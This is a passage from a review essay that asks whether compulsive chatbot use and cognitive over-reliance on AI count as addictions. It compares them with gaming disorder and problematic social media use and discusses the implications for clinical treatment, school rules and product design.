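Some of the evidence they asked for has since appeared in the Reddit accounts and the clinical cases, but these describe individuals. Clinicians have not yet examined a group of patients and traced their impairment to chatbot use.

The 2026 review *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* also supports the critics. It covers 22 studies with original data and rates the evidence from 16 as weaker and from six as moderate. Deyu Yan chose and rated all the studies alone, so another reviewer might have rated them differently.

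The Psychiatric Times commentary *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (2025) compares free chatbots to the free samples a drug dealer hands out at a schoolyard, but it calls it "far too early" to add chatbot addiction to the DSM or ICD because there are so few systematic studies. It recommends instead that clinicians ask about chatbot use when a patient develops new symptoms or gets worse.

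### An old vulnerability in a new medium

A third view is that the problem starts with the person, not the chatbot. *The adaptive ecological trap*, a study of AI dependency among adolescents, applies Kardefelt-Winther's theory of compensation to schoolwork as well as feelings. A teenager may turn to AI because she has nobody to talk to or can't do her schoolwork.

Nagata and colleagues cite a study in which adolescents who had more difficulty with self-control, emotions and planning were more likely to use AI and found it more useful for school. In another study they cite, depressed students were more likely to use conversational AI for company, but not more likely to use it for learning. The panel studies also fit this view, because loneliness and depression predicted later AI use more consistently than AI use predicted later loneliness and depression.

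But an earlier vulnerability doesn't rule out addiction. The I-PACE model begins with a vulnerable person, and many people with gaming disorder had low wellbeing before they developed it. Compensation and addiction differ in what happens when the original problem goes away. A new student who talks to a chatbot every night because she is lonely would cut back once she had friends if she were compensating, but would find it hard to cut back if she were addicted. A study that followed lonely first-year students until they had settled in could test this.

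Vulnerability can't explain all the harm either. In the Turkish maths trial, students randomly assigned to practise with GPT Base learned less, so loneliness, anxiety or weak maths skills beforehand can't account for the result. Students with these problems might still rely on AI more when they have the choice.

### What AI adds

Those who consider heavy AI use a new kind of problem point first to how chatbots reply. According to Vasiliu, achievement and competition keep gamers playing, and people on social media seek unpredictable approval, whereas a chatbot always gives an immediate, personal answer. *Human 2.0?* adds that using an AI companion, unlike using social media, involves no contact with other people.

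It is less clear why such replies would be addictive. Vasiliu also describes a hypothesis that chatbots hold people's attention because their answers are partly unpredictable, and that a nearly satisfactory answer works like a near miss on a slot machine. This hypothesis treats uncertainty, rather than certainty, as the attraction. Both could play a part, because a user knows that an answer will come but not how good it will be. Researchers could test this by varying the two factors separately, for instance by delaying some replies and making others less consistent in quality.

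AI already helps run games and choose what people see on social media, so adaptation is a matter of degree. Hu and colleagues accordingly describe AI addiction as an extension of internet addiction to systems that respond and adapt. But a chatbot does this in conversation, and users can become attached to a particular chatbot in a way they are unlikely to with a feed.

*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes the term "AI attachment dysregulation" for a harmful bond with a particular AI companion. People with this problem can't adapt when that companion changes or disappears, even if an equally capable assistant is available. The editorial presents this as a hypothesis, not an established syndrome. The hypothesis would gain support if difficulty letting go of one companion predicted lasting distress better than general dependence on AI did.

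When the company behind Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, users on a Reddit forum expressed grief and anger. Vasiliu considers these reactions similar to withdrawal. But people also grieve for a friend or a pet without being addicted to them. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* suggests that distress may be an expected response when a company suddenly ends a service people rely on for support. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a review of how people respond when companion AIs change or vanish, finds that the evidence doesn't establish emotional dependency on these AIs as a clinical disorder.

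Attachment is not a disorder either. *Human-AI attachment* describes a strict definition, under which a person is attached to an AI if she seeks it out when upset, reliably finds comfort or safety in it and is very distressed when separated from it. Most children feel this way about their parents. Distress at separation may therefore show that the bond matters to someone without showing that it harms her.

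The third novelty is that AI does the user's work, such as writing an essay, which no game or social feed does. This is less new among other tools. A driver who always follows a navigation system, for example, may never learn the way. Yankouskaya and colleagues think dependence on ChatGPT could go further, because a navigation system only plans routes and drivers can often return to maps or memory when it fails. A student who has used AI for every essay since she was twelve may have no earlier skill to return to.

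### The dispute over gaming disorder

Researchers had much the same argument about gaming before it became a diagnosis. In 2017, Espen Aarseth and colleagues, including Kardefelt-Winther, asked the WHO to drop its proposal for gaming disorder. They thought the research was poor and the criteria relied too heavily on those for gambling and substance use. Researchers did not agree on the symptoms or how to measure them.

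Aarseth's group also predicted harm from the diagnosis itself. Worried parents and doctors would seek treatment for healthy children, and millions of ordinary players would face stigma. Researchers would stop asking where normal play ends and spend their time confirming that the disorder existed.

Other researchers replied that the benefits of a diagnosis outweighed these risks. Joël Billieux and colleagues argued that the WHO's definition already protected healthy players from being diagnosed, because it required functional impairment. Billieux later co-wrote the paper against "ChatGPT addiction" with Ciudad-Fernández. His two positions are consistent, because he asks for evidence of impairment in both cases and finds it only for gaming.

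In *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11*, the psychiatrist Naomi Fineberg supports the decision to group addictive behaviours with substance use disorders, because she sees the same process of addiction in both.

The WHO published the full requirements for the diagnosis in 2024, ten years after a work group on addictive behaviours began, according to Saunders (2025) in *Alcohol, Drugs and Addictive Behaviors in ICD-11*. Potenza (2025), in *Online Behavioral Addictions*, describes further work, with WHO groups involved, on questionnaires and interviews for diagnosing such disorders. Research on AI has no such common standard. These advances in diagnosis don't settle Aarseth's worry about healthy children, which depends on how many of them doctors diagnose by mistake.

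The prediction about research looks better supported. *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* criticises the "confirmatory approach", in which researchers apply the criteria for substance addiction to one behaviour after another. It says this practice accelerated after DSM-5 grouped gambling with substance addictions in 2013, so the gaming diagnosis did not start it, but many questionnaires about AI use follow the same approach.

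The study also found that two standard symptoms, preoccupation (salience) and tolerance, do not indicate problematic social media use. If the same is true of AI, a student who often thinks about ChatGPT and uses it more each term could score as partly addicted when she is only enthusiastic. In the PUGenAIS-9 study, preoccupation was one of the two symptoms with the highest average scores.

### Three tests for further addictions

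ICD-11 leaves room for addictive behaviours other than gambling and gaming, but it doesn't specify which ones qualify. In 2020, Brand, Rumpf and colleagues, in *Which conditions should be considered as disorders*, proposed a way to decide. The person should first meet the same requirements as for gaming disorder, including impaired control and functional impairment. Research on the behaviour should then pass three tests:

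1. Several studies, including some of people seeking treatment, show that the behaviour causes real impairment. The harm must come from this behaviour and not from another mental disorder or a wider set of problem behaviours.
2. Theories of addiction explain the behaviour best. If they don't, it may belong with impulse-control or obsessive-compulsive disorders.
3. Several teams, using different methods, find the same psychological processes as in other addictions, such as craving set off by reminders. A few studies with a new questionnaire are not enough.

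The last warning could have been written about AI.

#### Gaming

Gaming already has its own diagnosis, so it is mainly a benchmark here. Clinicians have treated people for problematic gaming, and researchers have built several addiction models specifically to explain it. Brand and colleagues cite behavioural and brain studies of craving, self-control and decision-making among gamers. The later German comparison found less robust differences in self-control for gaming than for shopping and pornography, but gaming still passes all three tests more clearly than social media or AI use does.

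#### Social media

Brand and colleagues judged the case for treating heavy social media use as an addiction to be weaker. Most studies of impairment used easily recruited volunteers and relied on questionnaire cut-offs to decide who was harmed. But researchers widely used addiction theories to explain the behaviour. Experiments found reactions to reminders of social media and problems with self-control similar to those in other addictions, though some brain studies suggested that the regions involved in self-control worked normally in heavy users.

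They concluded that a clinician could use the residual ICD-11 category for a patient whose distress and impairment came mainly from loss of control over social media. They wanted more studies of patients before researchers accepted the category in general. Five years later, Potenza still wrote only that problematic social media use "may be considered" for it.

#### Compulsive chatbot use

Some chatbot users seem to meet the personal requirements for addiction, because they try to stop, fail and neglect other parts of their lives. But the research falls far short of the first test, because it consists mostly of surveys, online accounts and a few clinical cases. Many of the patients also had depression, anxiety or psychosis, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm came from the chatbot.

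Addiction theory could explain why some people can't stop roleplaying with AI, but nobody has shown that it explains this better than compensation for unmet needs does. For users of AI companions, attachment is another possible explanation. A useful study would measure craving, loneliness and attachment in the same people and test which best predicts failed attempts to stop.

There is almost no evidence on mechanisms. Isbulan and colleagues describe an experiment in Bogotá in which young adults valued using generative AI above money under certain conditions. This shows that AI can be rewarding, which is necessary for addiction but far from sufficient. A student with an essay due in an hour might sensibly choose ChatGPT over a small payment. Researchers could instead show heavy users a chatbot's logo or a notification and measure whether it triggered cravings or weakened their self-control,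 as they have for social media.

#### Cognitive over-reliance

Over-reliance on AI doesn't require impaired control, so it is ruled out as an addiction before the three tests apply. The Turkish trial provides experimental evidence that over-reliance causes harm, and there is no such evidence for compulsive chatbot use. But a lower mark on one maths exam is not clinical impairment, and the students were not seeking treatment.

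Addiction theory is also the wrong explanation, because students can lose practice whether or not they crave the tool that replaced it. The young adults who called themselves dependent on AI mostly disagreed with statements about feeling uneasy without it, which is evidence against withdrawal being part of the mechanism. But Isbulan and colleagues found that over-reliance correlated with some addiction symptoms, so a person can have both problems.

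| Behaviour | Impaired control | Clinical impairment | Addiction theory explains it best | Same mechanisms as other addictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming disorder | Required for diagnosis | Passes | Passes, though some researchers dispute it | Passes |
| Problematic social media use | Reported, with mixed evidence | Partly passes | Widely accepted | Partly passes, with mixed findings |
| Compulsive chatbot use | Reported by some users | Too few data, mainly individual cases | Not compared with rival explanations | Almost no data |
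| Cognitive over-reliance | Not required | Harm to learning, but no evidence of clinical impairment | Fails | No good evidence |

### Being unable to stop and being unable to manage without

"Dependent" can describe someone who can't stop using a tool or someone who can't do a task without it. In *Effects of Large Language Model–Based Offerings on the Well-Being of Students*, a student who had ChatGPT do homework said, "I don't know what I would do without it." A gamer might say the same about a game, but the student was describing a convenience rather than a craving, because the reason given was that homework would otherwise waste time.

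A break from AI would help to distinguish losing control of its use from losing a skill to it. Suppose a man who roleplays with a chatbot every night and a programmer who has AI write all her code both spend a week at a cabin with no internet. The man has lost control of his use, and by the second evening he is restless and drives to the nearest town for a signal. The programmer hasn't, and she doesn't think about AI all week. But when she has to fix a fault at work while the AI is down, she finds that she has lost a skill her job may depend on.

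If AI is nearly always available and she checks its work well, giving up the skill could be a reasonable trade, much like no longer doing long division by hand. The harm depends on whether she still needs the skill, for example to notice when the AI is wrong. Yankouskaya and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to trust AI recommendations even when they are flawed. The trade is less likely to be reasonable for a student, because exercises are usually meant to build the skill rather than to obtain the answer.

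Yankouskaya and colleagues also cite research in which people who often relied on AI for medical decisions were more likely to be unable to decide when it was unavailable. They liken this to withdrawal. The difficulty could equally come from facing a hard decision without the usual information or recent practice. To call it withdrawal, researchers would need to show that people also feel distress when they have no decision to make.

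*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that dependence scales may confuse emotional with functional dependence. Adding a few words to the questions would help distinguish the two. For example, "I feel anxious without AI" could become "I feel anxious without AI even when I have nothing to do". A programmer who needs AI only for work would disagree with the new version, while someone who depends on it emotionally would agree.

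### What depends on the label

#### Treatment

A diagnosis could help people get treatment where insurers or health services require one, and it would let researchers compare patients. It could also lead a clinician to treat the chatbot use and miss the depression behind it. Until there is better evidence, Vasiliu suggests looking for four features: loss of control, functional impairment, reliance on AI to manage emotions, and continued use despite known harm. He offers them as a tentative guide, not as criteria for a disorder.

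The list would identify the man at the cabin if his use was damaging his life, but it would probably miss the programmer, who needs practice more than therapy. A clinician can help either of them without first deciding whether AI addiction exists.

#### School rules

A school that thinks of AI use mainly as an addiction will look for students who can't stop, and may overlook one who has ChatGPT do her homework in ten minutes. The results for GPT Tutor suggest that a rule about which tasks AI may do would help her more than a time limit.

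Vasiliu relays a recommendation that teachers set work students can't complete with a chatbot. Current models can complete most written homework, so in practice this means more writing and problem-solving under supervision. This protects students whether or not they are dependent, and no one has to label them as dependent.

#### Product design

To reduce compulsive use, companies could start with the obvious features, those that bring people back when they had meant to stop. Vasiliu mentions daily streaks and the emails notifying Character.AI users that a chatbot has started a conversation. Companies could switch these off by default. That would do little for over-reliance, where a student opens the chatbot because she has an assignment. A study mode that requires her to try the assignment herself first would suit her better, although she can avoid it by opening another chatbot.

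Emotional dependence calls for more care, because a sudden change can cause distress. When users were angry at a ChatGPT version designed to reduce dependence, Psychiatric Times described their anger as withdrawal, but some of them may have preferred the old product. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* treats the sudden loss of a supportive AI service partly as a consumer protection issue. On that view, a company that plans to alter or close a companion chatbot owes its users fair warning, whether they are addicted to it, attached to it or only used to it.
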